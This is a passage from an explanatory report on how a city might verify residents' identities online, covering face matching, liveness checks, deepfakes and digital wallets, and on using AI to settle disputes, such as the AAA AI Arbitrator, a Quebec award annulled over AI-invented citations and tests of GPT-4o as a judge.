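### From a selfie to an account

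Proofing someone over the internet usually takes five steps.

1. Document check. Dorina photographs her identity card. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares her details with an official record.
2. Selfie. She takes a picture or a short video of her face.
3. Liveness test. Software estimates whether a living person is in front of the camera, as opposed to a printed photo, a screen or a mask. It may ask her to turn her head.
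4. Face comparison. A learned model scores how similar the selfie and the card photo are, and a score above the threshold counts as a match.
5. Account binding. The city opens an account and links it to something Dorina will log in with, such as a key stored on her phone.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set detailed rules for identity proofing at three levels of assurance. They are written for US government services, but any city can copy them into a contract.

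| Level | How proofing happens | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online or in person, with one piece of evidence | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities |
| 2 | Online or in person, with more evidence and stricter checks | Stolen documents, basic forgeries, trickery |
| 3 | In person with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric such as a face or fingerprint | Advanced forgeries and more sophisticated trickery |

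Level 2 doesn't require face recognition. Staff can compare the applicant with the photo, or the city can post a code to an address it has checked against an official source.

NIST sets three separate levels for authentication. The lowest accepts a single factor, such as a password. The middle level requires two different factors, and the service must also offer a method that resists phishing. The highest requires proof that the user holds a cryptographic key. A city can choose different levels for different services. Redirecting someone's benefits needs much more identity proofing than reserving a library book, which may need none.

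Where a provider automates the checks, NIST limits how often they may go wrong.

| Check | Error | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Accepts a fake | 1 in 10 |
| Document | Rejects a genuine document | 1 in 10 |
| Liveness | Accepts an impostor's attack | Under 7 in 100 |
| One-to-one face comparison | Accepts two different people as one | 1 in 10,000 |
| One-to-one face comparison | Fails to recognise the right person | 1 in 100 |
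| One-to-many face search | Wrongly reports that someone is in the database | 1 in 1,000 searches |

The document check has by far the loosest limits, though suppliers like to talk about face recognition. If 100,000 honest people apply, a system that only just meets these limits will reject 10,000 at the document check and another 900 at the face comparison. Many will get through on a second try, perhaps in better light, but a city should ask for the error rates of the whole process.

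### The arithmetic of matching

A system makes a false match when it accepts two different people as one, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise the right person. In a one-to-one check, a false match lets a thief into someone else's account, while a false non-match shuts out the owner.

Here too, a higher threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more genuine users. Suppose that at a threshold of 70, the software accepts one impostor in 10,000 and turns away one genuine user in 200. Raising the threshold to 80 might mean accepting only one impostor in a million but turning away one genuine user in 50. A better algorithm can reduce both errors, but the city still has to choose how to balance them when it sets the threshold.

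False matches multiply in a database search. Suppose a city searches a million faces to see whether a new applicant already has an account, using software with a false match rate of one in a million. The chance that any one comparison is correct is 0.999999. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If a system compares each newcomer with a million enrolled people and has a false match rate of one in a million, about 63 of every 100 honest newcomers would look like people trying to register twice. To stay within NIST's limit of one false match in 1,000 searches, the rate would have to be about one in a billion. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, which is only approximately true because relatives resemble each other and some search algorithms don't make a million separate comparisons. NIST therefore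 wants providers to test on a database at least 90% as large as the real one. It also forbids them to refuse an enrolment because of a search result until a person has confirmed the match.

False non-matches add up when people log in often. If residents log in by face 20 million times a year and the false non-match rate is 1%, the system wrongly refuses 200,000 of those logins.

The harm from wrongly refusing people depends on who gets refused. Suppose a city has 400,000 users who each log in 50 times a year, and the software wrongly refuses 1% of logins. If the refusals fall evenly, each user is refused about once every two years and simply tries again. The same rate would result if the software never recognised 4,000 users and always recognised everyone else, which would exclude those 4,000 people from the city's services. A supplier's average error rate would be the same in both cases,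 so the city should count how many people fail repeatedly.

### How good face recognition is now

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) presents results from NIST's tests of commercial algorithms. In one example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that photographs of different people would produce less than once in two million comparisons.

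Searches have also become more accurate. In 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 the supplier IDEMIA reported that it had cut its errors on visa photos by more than 40% in a year (ID Tech, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026). A city that signs a ten-year contract without upgrades may end up with an algorithm far worse than those available by then.

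Grother says a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo isn't too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. Some ordinary residents don't meet those conditions. Teenagers' faces change quickly, and one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose stored photos were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Other algorithms did much better. Telling identical twins apart remains a problem, and about 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin.

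Error rates also differ between groups. Grother reports results for one algorithm at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 born in Ghana. A thief impersonating a man of similar age and origin would therefore be about 15 times as likely to succeed if both were born in Ghana as if both were born in Poland.

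In a database search, the same weakness leads to false accusations. One algorithm, with its threshold set to produce a false match in 1 search out of 500, wrongly matched East Asian women in 1 search out of 16 and East European men in about 1 out of 1,300. A city that used such software to look for duplicate accounts would send a far larger share of innocent East Asian women than of innocent East European men to manual review.

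The two kinds of error need different remedies. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches often come from bad photographs, such as those taken in light too dim for dark skin or with the camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. A city can prevent some of these errors with better kiosks and instructions. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, which can happen because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. To reduce those differences, the city would need a better algorithm.

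NIST allows the error rate for any group, defined by sex, age or skin tone, to be at most 25% worse than the overall rate. Grother's figures are by country of birth, so they don't directly show who would pass, but a fifteenfold gap is a reason to ask a supplier for its results by group, which NIST requires providers to publish at least in summary. The city can't give each group its own threshold, because NIST requires a single fixed one. Raising that threshold protects the group with the most false matches but turns away more genuine users in every group.

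### Deepfakes and injected video

More accurate face comparison does little to stop someone who uses a convincing fake of the right face. Faces are also much easier to copy than fingerprints, since photos of most people's faces are on social media or an employer's website.

In a presentation attack, the impostor holds something up to the camera, such as a mask or a screen playing a video of the victim. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds a video straight into the app or the connection. Generative AI can now produce that video and make the person in it turn their head on request. Live video calls with a member of staff are vulnerable too.

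A system that meets NIST's 7% limit for presentation attacks can still be vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who could try 20 times would have a 77% chance of getting in. Real attempts are not independent, because a mask that fails once will probably fail again, but the calculation shows why the city should limit attempts.

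NIST requires providers to guard against injection attacks by looking for signs of a fake camera or a tampered phone and analysing the video for traces of forgery. On a video call, staff must also ask the applicant to do something unpredictable, such as pass a hand in front of their face. NIST acknowledges that liveness tests and live document capture can't stop every injection attack. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks, but providers must measure how many of the available fakes they miss and give clients the figures on request, so a city should ask for them.

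Independent testing is only starting to cover injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has new criteria that cover detecting these attacks. The supplier iProov (2025) announced that an accredited laboratory had tested its product against a European standard for injection attacks, and said no other vendor met NIST's new biometric requirements. But a laboratory can only test the attacks it knows about, and there are few public figures on how often injected video succeeds against real services.

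Research on a related fraud suggests that detection software will struggle with new methods. An accomplice can apply for a passport with a morph, a picture that blends two faces so that both people match it. The passport is then genuine, so a city's document check will pass it. Grother explains that software which examines the picture alone can be effective against the morphing tools covered in its training but doesn't generalise to unfamiliar ones. Comparing the picture with a live photo works more generally, but this happens only once the passport is in use.

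Given this uncertainty, a city should decide whether to accept a selfie based on the harm a mistake could cause. A selfie may be enough to open an account for booking a sports hall, but before redirecting a pension, the city should ask for stronger evidence, such as a visit to a counter or a credential that doesn't depend on how a face looks.

### Proof by signature

A digital wallet is an app that stores credentials, each a set of facts signed by the body that vouches for them. If a wholesaler needs to know that Dorina holds a trading permit, she can show the permit credential from her wallet.

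1. The city puts the facts of her permit into a credential and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the city has. The credential also names a public key that belongs to her phone.
2. The wholesaler's website asks for proof of a permit and sends a fresh random number.
3. Dorina unlocks the wallet and agrees. Her phone signs the random number with its own private key and sends it with the credential.
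4. The website uses the city's public key to check that the city signed these facts and that nobody has changed them. It uses the phone's public key to check that the reply came from the right phone.

The random number prevents a thief from replaying an old reply. Some credentials also let Dorina reveal one fact and hide the rest, so she could prove she is over 18 without giving her address.

None of these steps uses AI. A signature check passes if the signature matches the data and fails if even one character has changed. With sound cryptography, nobody can in practice forge a signature without the private key. Software can run the check without a person reviewing each result, and deepfakes don't affect it. Face matching, by contrast, relies on a learned model to estimate how likely it is that two faces belong to the same person, and somebody has to choose the threshold for accepting a match.

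But a signature only proves that the issuer vouched for something and that somebody unlocked the phone, not that the issuer was right. Someone still had to decide that the person who received the credential was Dorina, perhaps with the same selfie and document check as before. Her brother may also know her passcode. And the city may have revoked the permit yesterday, so the website needs an up-to-date list of cancelled credentials.

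Recovering an account is even harder. If Dorina loses her phone, she loses the key that proves who she is. If the city lets her replace that key with a selfie, her account is no more secure than the selfie check, because a thief can also claim to have lost a phone. Security questions, such as the name of a first school, don't solve this, and NIST bans them as a way of verifying identity. It recommends that people register at least two ways of logging in from the start, so that if they lose one, they don't have to go through identity proofing again.

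### The EU's wallet deadline

Every EU country must offer its people at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The launch will probably be uneven. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI* reports that the European Commission doubted every country would be ready. It also cites ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which wrote that in early 2026 no EU wallet had been deployed or certified and the specification was still unfinished.

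A 2026 document from the Council of the EU is more positive, reporting that all member states are developing wallets and rating the wallet as the only area of digital policy with significant progress. GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* lists France, Italy and Austria among the countries with live or advanced pilot wallets, and Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Malta among those where wallets are delayed or offer only some of the functions. These accounts can all be true, because a national wallet can be in use before it meets the EU's final requirements.

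The rules on enrolment were among the last to arrive. The Commission published them on 8 April 2026, less than nine months before the deadline, according to Namirial's *Status-Check* (2026). Privacy groups say the draft rules add mandatory facial checks that weren't in the original law and weaken its protections against tracking.

Residents don't have to use the wallet. In Estonia, for example, they can keep using an ID card or Mobile-ID, according to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. Cities should therefore plan to accept wallets while keeping other ways for residents to identify themselves.

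### Fingerprints at the ration shop

The best evidence on the effects of requiring stricter proof of identity comes from India. Aadhaar, the national identity system, links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. The state of Jharkhand began requiring Aadhaar authentication, usually by fingerprint, from people collecting subsidised food at ration shops. It wanted to reduce leakage, meaning subsidised food that never reaches the people entitled to it. For example, a shopkeeper might record a sale to someone who never came and sell the grain privately.

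*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used large randomised and natural experiments to study identity verification reforms. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage. Leakage fell when the state started using the electronic sales records to cut deliveries to shops that should still have had grain in stock. Many shops no longer had that grain, and their customers bore some of the shortfall.

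The economists attribute the harm mainly to decisions about how to manage the transition, rather than to biometrics themselves. A government can make those decisions differently, but a city that makes them badly can cut off thousands of people even if its scanners are accurate.

Supporters of Aadhaar often cite the falling number of claimants as proof that it removed "ghosts", people who existed only on paper. Some economists reply that many of the missing claimants were real people excluded by failed scans or re-verification. Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* reports that no independent study has cleanly separated the two groups. A city would have the same difficulty if benefit claims fell after it introduced face checks. To find out why, it would have to contact a sample of the people who stopped claiming.

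Biometric checks can also help the people they apply to. In Andhra Pradesh, a randomised trial covering about 19 million people found that biometric smartcards reduced leakage and payment delays. That programme started three years before Aadhaar and used a separate database, so the trial isn't evidence for Aadhaar itself.

### When the software says no

A fallback route is part of the identity system, so the city should include it when measuring errors. If an office can verify nine in ten of the 4,000 residents whom the software never recognised, 400 people remain shut out. A three-month queue at that office would shut out all 4,000 for that time.

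NIST requires providers to have a process for resolving complaints that is easy to find and use. It also recommends trusted referees, who are staff with extra training to decide cases that don't fit the normal process, such as a recent change of name or a fire that destroyed someone's papers. An applicant reference, such as a social worker, can vouch for a homeless person, but must first prove their own identity to at least the same level. For adults, NIST recommends trusted referees and applicant references but does not require them, so a city that wants them should put them in the contract.

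Having the referee compare the selfie and the card photo again is often a poor second check because, as Grother notes, current algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. People can still do better with twins and siblings, with faces they know well, and when a small feature such as a mole rules out a match. In most other cases the referee needs different evidence, such as a code sent by post, an old tenancy record or a call to the social worker.

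Attackers will use the fallback if it is easier than the main route. A thief who can't beat the liveness test may phone the help desk and say that the camera is broken. A code sent by post slows mass fraud but is a weak defence against a relative who opens the mail. NIST says that every route should give comparable assurance overall, and that providers must guard against staff who collude with fraudsters.

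Some services can ask for less proof of identity. A resident shouldn't have to pass a face check to object to a fine, because there is little to gain by impersonating someone to contest their parking ticket. The city can accept the objection first and verify the resident's identity before it pays a refund.

### Agents that act for residents

Residents will increasingly use AI agents to deal with the city. If a resident gives an agent her password, the platform can't tell the agent from her, and the agent can do everything she can, including changing her bank details.

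She could instead give the agent its own signed credential. This might authorize it to renew one permit on Dorina's behalf and spend up to 80 euros, and expire on Friday. The platform would check the signature and refuse anything outside those limits. Dorina could cancel the credential without changing her own login, and the city's records would show which actions were hers.

Existing technology handles this simple case fairly well. Verification gets harder when Dorina's agent delegates the form to a second agent, which delegates to a third. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, say each step should only narrow what the next agent may do, but they found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain. They also cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

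ITU's new focus group is meant to produce common definitions, designs for identity and trust systems, and a plan for future standards. Its second meeting is not due until January 2027, according to Advanced Television's *ITU launches initiative to build trust in AI behaviour* (2026), so finished standards are some way off.

Even a perfect credential would show only whose agent it is and what the agent may do. The agent could still misread Dorina's instructions and renew the wrong permit without exceeding its permissions. Until there are standards for longer chains of delegation, a city could accept only agents that hold a credential directly from a resident, restrict them to actions the city can reverse, and ask Dorina herself to confirm a new bank account.

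## From assisted negotiation to binding rulings

Dorina can still accept the city's offer to halve her fine, or wait for a ruling on her objection. Software can help with either, but a deal and a ruling get their authority from different sources.

### Consent and law

In negotiation, the two sides look for terms that both will accept. In mediation, a third person helps them but can't impose terms. In arbitration, an arbitrator imposes a result, called an award, which binds the parties because they agreed beforehand to accept it. Adjudication also ends in a binding ruling, but the judge or tribunal gets its power from the law and doesn't need the parties' consent.

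Software can do more or less of the work in any of these.

| What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Guides the parties | Work out their own terms |
| Proposes terms | Accept or refuse them |
| Summarises the evidence | Weigh it and rule |
| Drafts a ruling | Check it, change it and sign it |
| Issues the ruling | Nothing, unless someone appeals |

### Guidance and offers

People often cite British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, as a model of online justice. It hears disputes in condominium buildings and small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, among other cases. Someone with a complaint can start with the Solution Explorer, a free rule-based questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question. At the end they get legal information and perhaps a template letter to send to the other side. If that doesn't work, they can file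 a claim. The parties then try to negotiate, a case manager tries to help them agree, and a tribunal member, rather than software, rules on whatever is left.

A city could copy the questionnaire fairly cheaply, but it would need to test the answers well because bad guidance is hard to detect. If the questionnaire wrongly tells Dorina that she has no grounds for objecting, she will probably pay, and no official will see the case.

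Software can also propose terms without judging who is right. In blind bidding, each side enters a secret figure. Suppose a resident claims for damage a pothole did to her car. If she enters 900 euros as the least she would accept and the city enters 1,000 as the most it would pay, the program settles the claim at the midpoint, 950. If she enters 1,200 instead, neither side learns the other's figure and the dispute continues. New York City used one such system, Cybersettle, in the 2000s for injury claims against the city.

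The offer to Dorina is different because it comes from her opponent. Her fine is 150 euros and the app will take 75. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of winning and would lose 40 euros in trade by contesting the fine. On average, contesting would cost her 100 euros (40% of 150, plus the 40), so it makes sense to pay the 75 even though she thinks she is probably in the right. If thousands of residents make the same calculation, the city can report that hardly anyone disputes its fines.

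A forecast of the ruling can also change which offers people accept. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, has a Resolution Simulator that predicts an outcome from one party's submission alone, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The forecast can't account for evidence that only the other side has, so a party who trusts it too much may turn down a fair offer.

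### Summaries and drafts

Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals deal with consumer disputes in which people represent themselves, and the evidence now often includes long WhatsApp exchanges. In September 2025 the magistrates got an AI tool that summarises the case documents. Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* announced that the parties could use it from November. They would see the facts, evidence and issues on both sides, which might help them settle, but the tool would not give legal advice.

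A summary can mislead a magistrate even if every sentence in it is true. If it leaves out the message in which the seller promised a refund, the magistrate may not go looking for it. The buyer would notice the omission at once, so it is a good idea to show the parties the same summary. People who work in arbitration seem warier of AI summaries than of AI calculations. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that in a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, 77% were comfortable with AI-assisted calculation of damages, costs and interest, while 66% supported AI summaries of the parties' submissions.

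Since February 2026, six judges at the Los Angeles County Superior Court and their research attorneys have been testing Learned Hand, a tool they use to research the law, summarise motions and help write tentative rulings, mainly in civil cases. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reported that the contract, worth about $314,000, permits tests on live cases, but the court said it was using only motions it had already decided. Old motions are a sensible place to start, because a judge can compare each draft with a ruling written without the tool.

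The contract also covers criminal cases, including motions to exclude evidence and challenges to past convictions. Officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether the tool is ready for these cases, and the company has not published the results of its accuracy and bias tests. One judge worried that colleagues would have trouble moving past the tool's first analysis. The parties may not know that this analysis exists and so may not challenge it, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document.

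Chinese courts have gone further with automation. The internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou hear disputes that arise online, such as those over web purchases and copyright, and conduct the cases online from filing to judgment. Elsewhere in the court system, software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, and some regions offer self-service mediation and "robojudges", according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). Despite the nickname, China's Supreme People's Court instructed the courts in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place.

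Estonia's "robot judge" is a myth. The justice ministry said in 2022 that it had no project to develop one and no ambition to start one, and was only looking for ways to automate procedural steps in the courts. It was correcting a 2019 report in *Wired* that it wanted an AI system to decide claims of less than €7,000, a story people have often cited as proof that a state can let a machine decide small claims.

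### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Developers had trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). It now also takes other commercial disputes. The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page, *AI Arbitrator*, describe the process.

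1. Opt-in. The claimant files online, pays $2,500 and agrees to the process. The other side has 10 business days to agree as well. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back, and a case that the AAA was already entitled to hear goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Submissions. The two sides take turns to upload arguments and documents, with 10 business days for each turn.
3. Appointment. The AI system picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. A party can object, for instance because of bias, and the system then picks another.
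4. Summaries. The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the result.
5. Draft. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. Signature. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties check the summaries, but they never see the analysis or the draft. If the AI misreads a clause about delays, only the human arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final. Afterwards the arbitrator can correct slips such as typing and calculation errors, but can't reconsider the decision.

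The arbitrator also depends on what the platform displays. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 list a known fault in which one page could wrongly show that the claimant had submitted no position statement, the document that sets out their case. The association asked users who saw this to contact it so it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and resolves disputes 20–25% faster. These figures are best read as projections. The AAA had published almost the same ones in October 2025, before the launch, as the outcome of "early testing" (American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*). According to Quinn Emanuel, the AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree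 to use it. There was no shortage of disputes, since people filed 580,000 cases of all kinds with the AAA in 2025. The AI Arbitrator's page still gives the percentages without a case count.

The projections don't fit together very well either. Akin Gump reports an AAA estimate that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40–50%. But if both sides use all the time the rules allow, the deadlines total 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting time for commenting on the summaries. The faster estimate therefore relies on people finishing early.

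In August 2026 the Canadian company ADR Chambers launched aiADR, a rival service for small disputes. The AI makes the findings and decides the case, and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound before the parties get the award, according to ADR Chambers (2026). At the AAA, the human arbitrator formally makes the decision rather than checking it, but the difference may be small in practice if both arbitrators start from a finished draft.

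### The Quebec award

An arbitrator in Quebec seems to have let AI write much of his reasoning without asking the parties. Centre de Santé Osman, a company that housed adults in need of care, claimed about C$1,225,000 in back payments from Santé Québec, the public health authority. Their agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. ARIHQ, the association representing Osman, gave notice nearly three years after the authority had refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, without considering whether Santé Québec owed the money.

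His analysis cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. It also cited a real labour tribunal decision that didn't support his point. The only other authorities in the award came from the parties (Arbitration Matters' *Québec*).

ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. One was that the 90-day limit violated public order, because Quebec's civil code gives people three years to bring a claim and doesn't let a contract shorten that period. The court rejected this argument. It thought the 90-day limit was valid, and even a legal error by the arbitrator would not have justified annulment, because annulment is not an appeal.

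The other ground was that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court accepted it on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitration did not follow the agreed procedure, and these parties had agreed that this particular arbitrator would decide. People choose an arbitrator for things like expertise and experience, and they are entitled to that person's own reasons. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, to ensure that the award reflects their own opinion. The court inferred from the invented authorities that he had probably handed over his decision-making power and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome", in Daily Jus's translation. It gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

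The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for help, much as they use researchers and translators, provided that the reasoning remains their own. A false citation does not always invalidate an award. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the irregularity must be significant enough to undermine the integrity of the process, and that the court also considers how it might have affected the award. Here the invented cases were central to the reasoning, and the court held that a party could reasonably believe a proper check might have made the arbitrator reconsider.

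That last point is a little strained. The court itself considered the 90-day limit valid, so the next arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. The annulment makes more sense as a ruling about who decides. The parties had a right to the first arbitrator's own judgment and did not get it, even if his conclusion was correct.

The case was also unusually easy to prove. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the problem of detecting too much reliance on AI when there is no mistake as obvious as an invented case. If the arbitrator had used a tool that checked its citations against a legal database, he could have signed its draft without reading it, and probably nobody would have known.

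### Two firms that agree

The Quebec award failed because the parties had not agreed to let AI do the arbitrator's work. The AAA's customers do agree to an AI draft. Arbitration Matters suggests that parties could go further and entrust the whole decision to AI, because the power to decide comes from them.

1. An award binds the parties because they agreed that it would.
2. People who may settle a dispute on any terms they like may also choose how to settle it, even by tossing a coin.
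3. So if both sides agree to accept an AI system's ruling, it binds them for the same reason that a human arbitrator's award would.

Suppose a builder and a roofing firm disagree about a $30,000 invoice. Both have lawyers and have been through arbitration before. They choose the AI Arbitrator after the dispute has begun, and either could have insisted on the ordinary process. They may sensibly prefer a cheap ruling that is occasionally wrong to a careful one that costs most of the $30,000. If the award goes against the roofing firm, it understood and accepted that risk.

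The second step needs a limit because the two firms can give up only their own rights. They can let software decide who pays for the roof, but not whether it is safe for the people underneath.

Their consent also means less if they are poorly informed. If the past awards used in training favoured builders over subcontractors, the roofer would be accepting a bias it had not been told about and could not examine. The design of a form can matter too. Until the AAA fixed the fault in July 2026, its online filing defaulted to a binding award, so a claimant who skipped that choice could have ended up with one by accident. Users must now choose between a binding and an advisory award.

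Courts may not treat the agreement as decisive. Akin Gump warns that the loser could resist enforcement in another country by arguing that the award was not "made by arbitrators", a phrase in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards abroad. A human signature reduces that risk, but a ruling issued by software alone would lack that protection.

### A resident who has to agree

Suppose that under clause 31 of the city app's terms, an AI system gives a final ruling on any disputed penalty. Dorina ticked the box because she couldn't apply for her permit without the app. Formally she has consented, just as the roofer did.

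Dorina's consent lacks almost everything that made the roofer's meaningful. She had to accept the clause to trade. Her opponent wrote it, chose the supplier and will use the system thousands of times, while she may use it once. She had no dispute in mind when she ticked the box, and she can't get a permit for this market from another city.

Dorina's fine comes from a bylaw, and the city could fine her even if she had never opened the app. Since the city's power over her doesn't rest on her agreement, the power to rule on her objection has to come from the law as well. Otherwise a city could abolish hearings by adding a paragraph to its terms. A city lawyer might answer that American courts regularly enforce the arbitration clauses in standard terms. Whether those clauses are fair to consumers is disputed, but a customer who dislikes a phone company's terms can sometimes find another company,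 and the customer's debt comes from their contract. Accuracy would not give a model authority over Dorina either, even if it outperformed human judges in every test.

Consent can still partly justify an AI ruling if the city asks for it after a resident objects and makes refusal easy. Once Dorina has objected, the app could offer her an AI ruling today or a human one in three weeks, at no charge and with the same fine at stake. The wait matters because if the human ruling takes eight months and her permit is suspended in the meantime, she will pick the software whatever she thinks of it.

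A safer arrangement is for the AI's ruling to bind only the city. If the AI finds for Dorina, the city cancels the fine. If it finds against her, a person hears her objection from the beginning, preferably without seeing the AI's ruling first, so she can't be worse off for trying. The city will cancel some fines it should have kept, but at 150 euros each it can afford a few mistakes. Staff should still check a sample of the cancellations, because people may learn which excuses work.

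### Parking tickets

Joanna Smith, an English High Court judge, told a conference in June 2026 that there was "definitely scope" for using AI in decisions, and that it could decide straightforward cases such as traffic or parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*). Parliament could authorise such rulings by statute, as it does for tribunals, so they would not depend on drivers' consent.

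India's Supreme Court has proposed stricter rules. Its draft regulations of 3 June 2026 would keep AI in the courts "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make the human decision-maker alone accountable, Kluwer Arbitration Blog reports. A month later the court condemned two company law tribunals for relying on AI-fabricated material. A parking ruling with no human decision-maker would be very unlikely to satisfy the draft, however simple the case.

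The Indian rule is clear, and it would prevent automated rulings from gradually spreading from parking tickets to evictions. But Ferrari and colleagues cite a backlog of 40 million cases in India's lower courts, and judges with that much work have a strong reason to sign drafts quickly. Their signatures would formally satisfy the rule even if they had not reviewed the drafts carefully.

Another weakness of Smith's proposal is that not all parking disputes are simple. A payment record can show whether a driver paid, but no database can settle whether a tree hid the sign or whether a driver stopped because his child was choking. It would be better to sort these disputes by the question they raise than by the type of case. A statute could let software cancel a ticket as soon as the record shows a valid payment for that car, place and time, and send every other objection to a person.

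## How well language models decide cases

A city that sends every difficult objection to a person will soon have a backlog. Language models can already write text that looks like a ruling, but whether they could decide such cases well depends partly on what counts as a good decision.

Suppose Ilse complains that the bar under her flat played loud music until one in the morning. Marek, the owner, says he turned it off at eleven and that the noise came from a party across the courtyard. His barman confirms this, while a neighbour supports Ilse but isn't sure which night it was. A bylaw forbids "unreasonable noise" after eleven, and the city may warn the bar, fine it or shorten its hours. Deciding this case well could mean several things.

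- Following the law: applying the bylaw and the permit that were in force that night, whoever is more likeable.
- Treating like cases alike: giving another bar the same result on the same evidence.
- Finding the facts: working out whether Marek's music was still playing at one.
- Reaching a just result: not ruining a business over one birthday party.
- Giving the true reasons: naming the grounds that really decided the case.

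A decision can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, if two bars get the same wrong ruling, the decisions are consistent but wrong. The main experiments comparing models with real judges test whether they follow the law.

### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal came from a real case at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes because he supported the forces that committed them. The legal question was whether prosecutors also had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

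The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed towards overturning it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or one who ridiculed the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

The precedent had no clear effect on the judges, but they were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unpleasant defendant. GPT-4o's rulings changed with the precedent but not with the defendant's character. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that situation, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Its rulings looked more like those of 91 law students who had taken the same test than like the judges' rulings.

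Legal scholars call GPT-4o's approach to deciding cases formalism, which means relying on legal rules and precedents alone. Legal realists think judges also respond to morality, policy and practical consequences, and are often right to do so.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it to take a realist approach, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and used policy arguments to defend the result. The defendant's character affected its answers only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling as a judge. A city that rewrites a model's instructions could therefore unintentionally change how the model decides cases.

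The experiment doesn't show that the judges broke the law. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, and a judge could argue that remorse is some evidence of what the defendant had intended. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents, because the full trial judgment was too long for it. The model is now old, since Posner and Saran posted a first version of *Judge AI* in January 2025. They later ran 14 more tests with different models and settings, and in 12 of these the results were also closer to the students' than to the judges'.

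### Kansas or Nebraska

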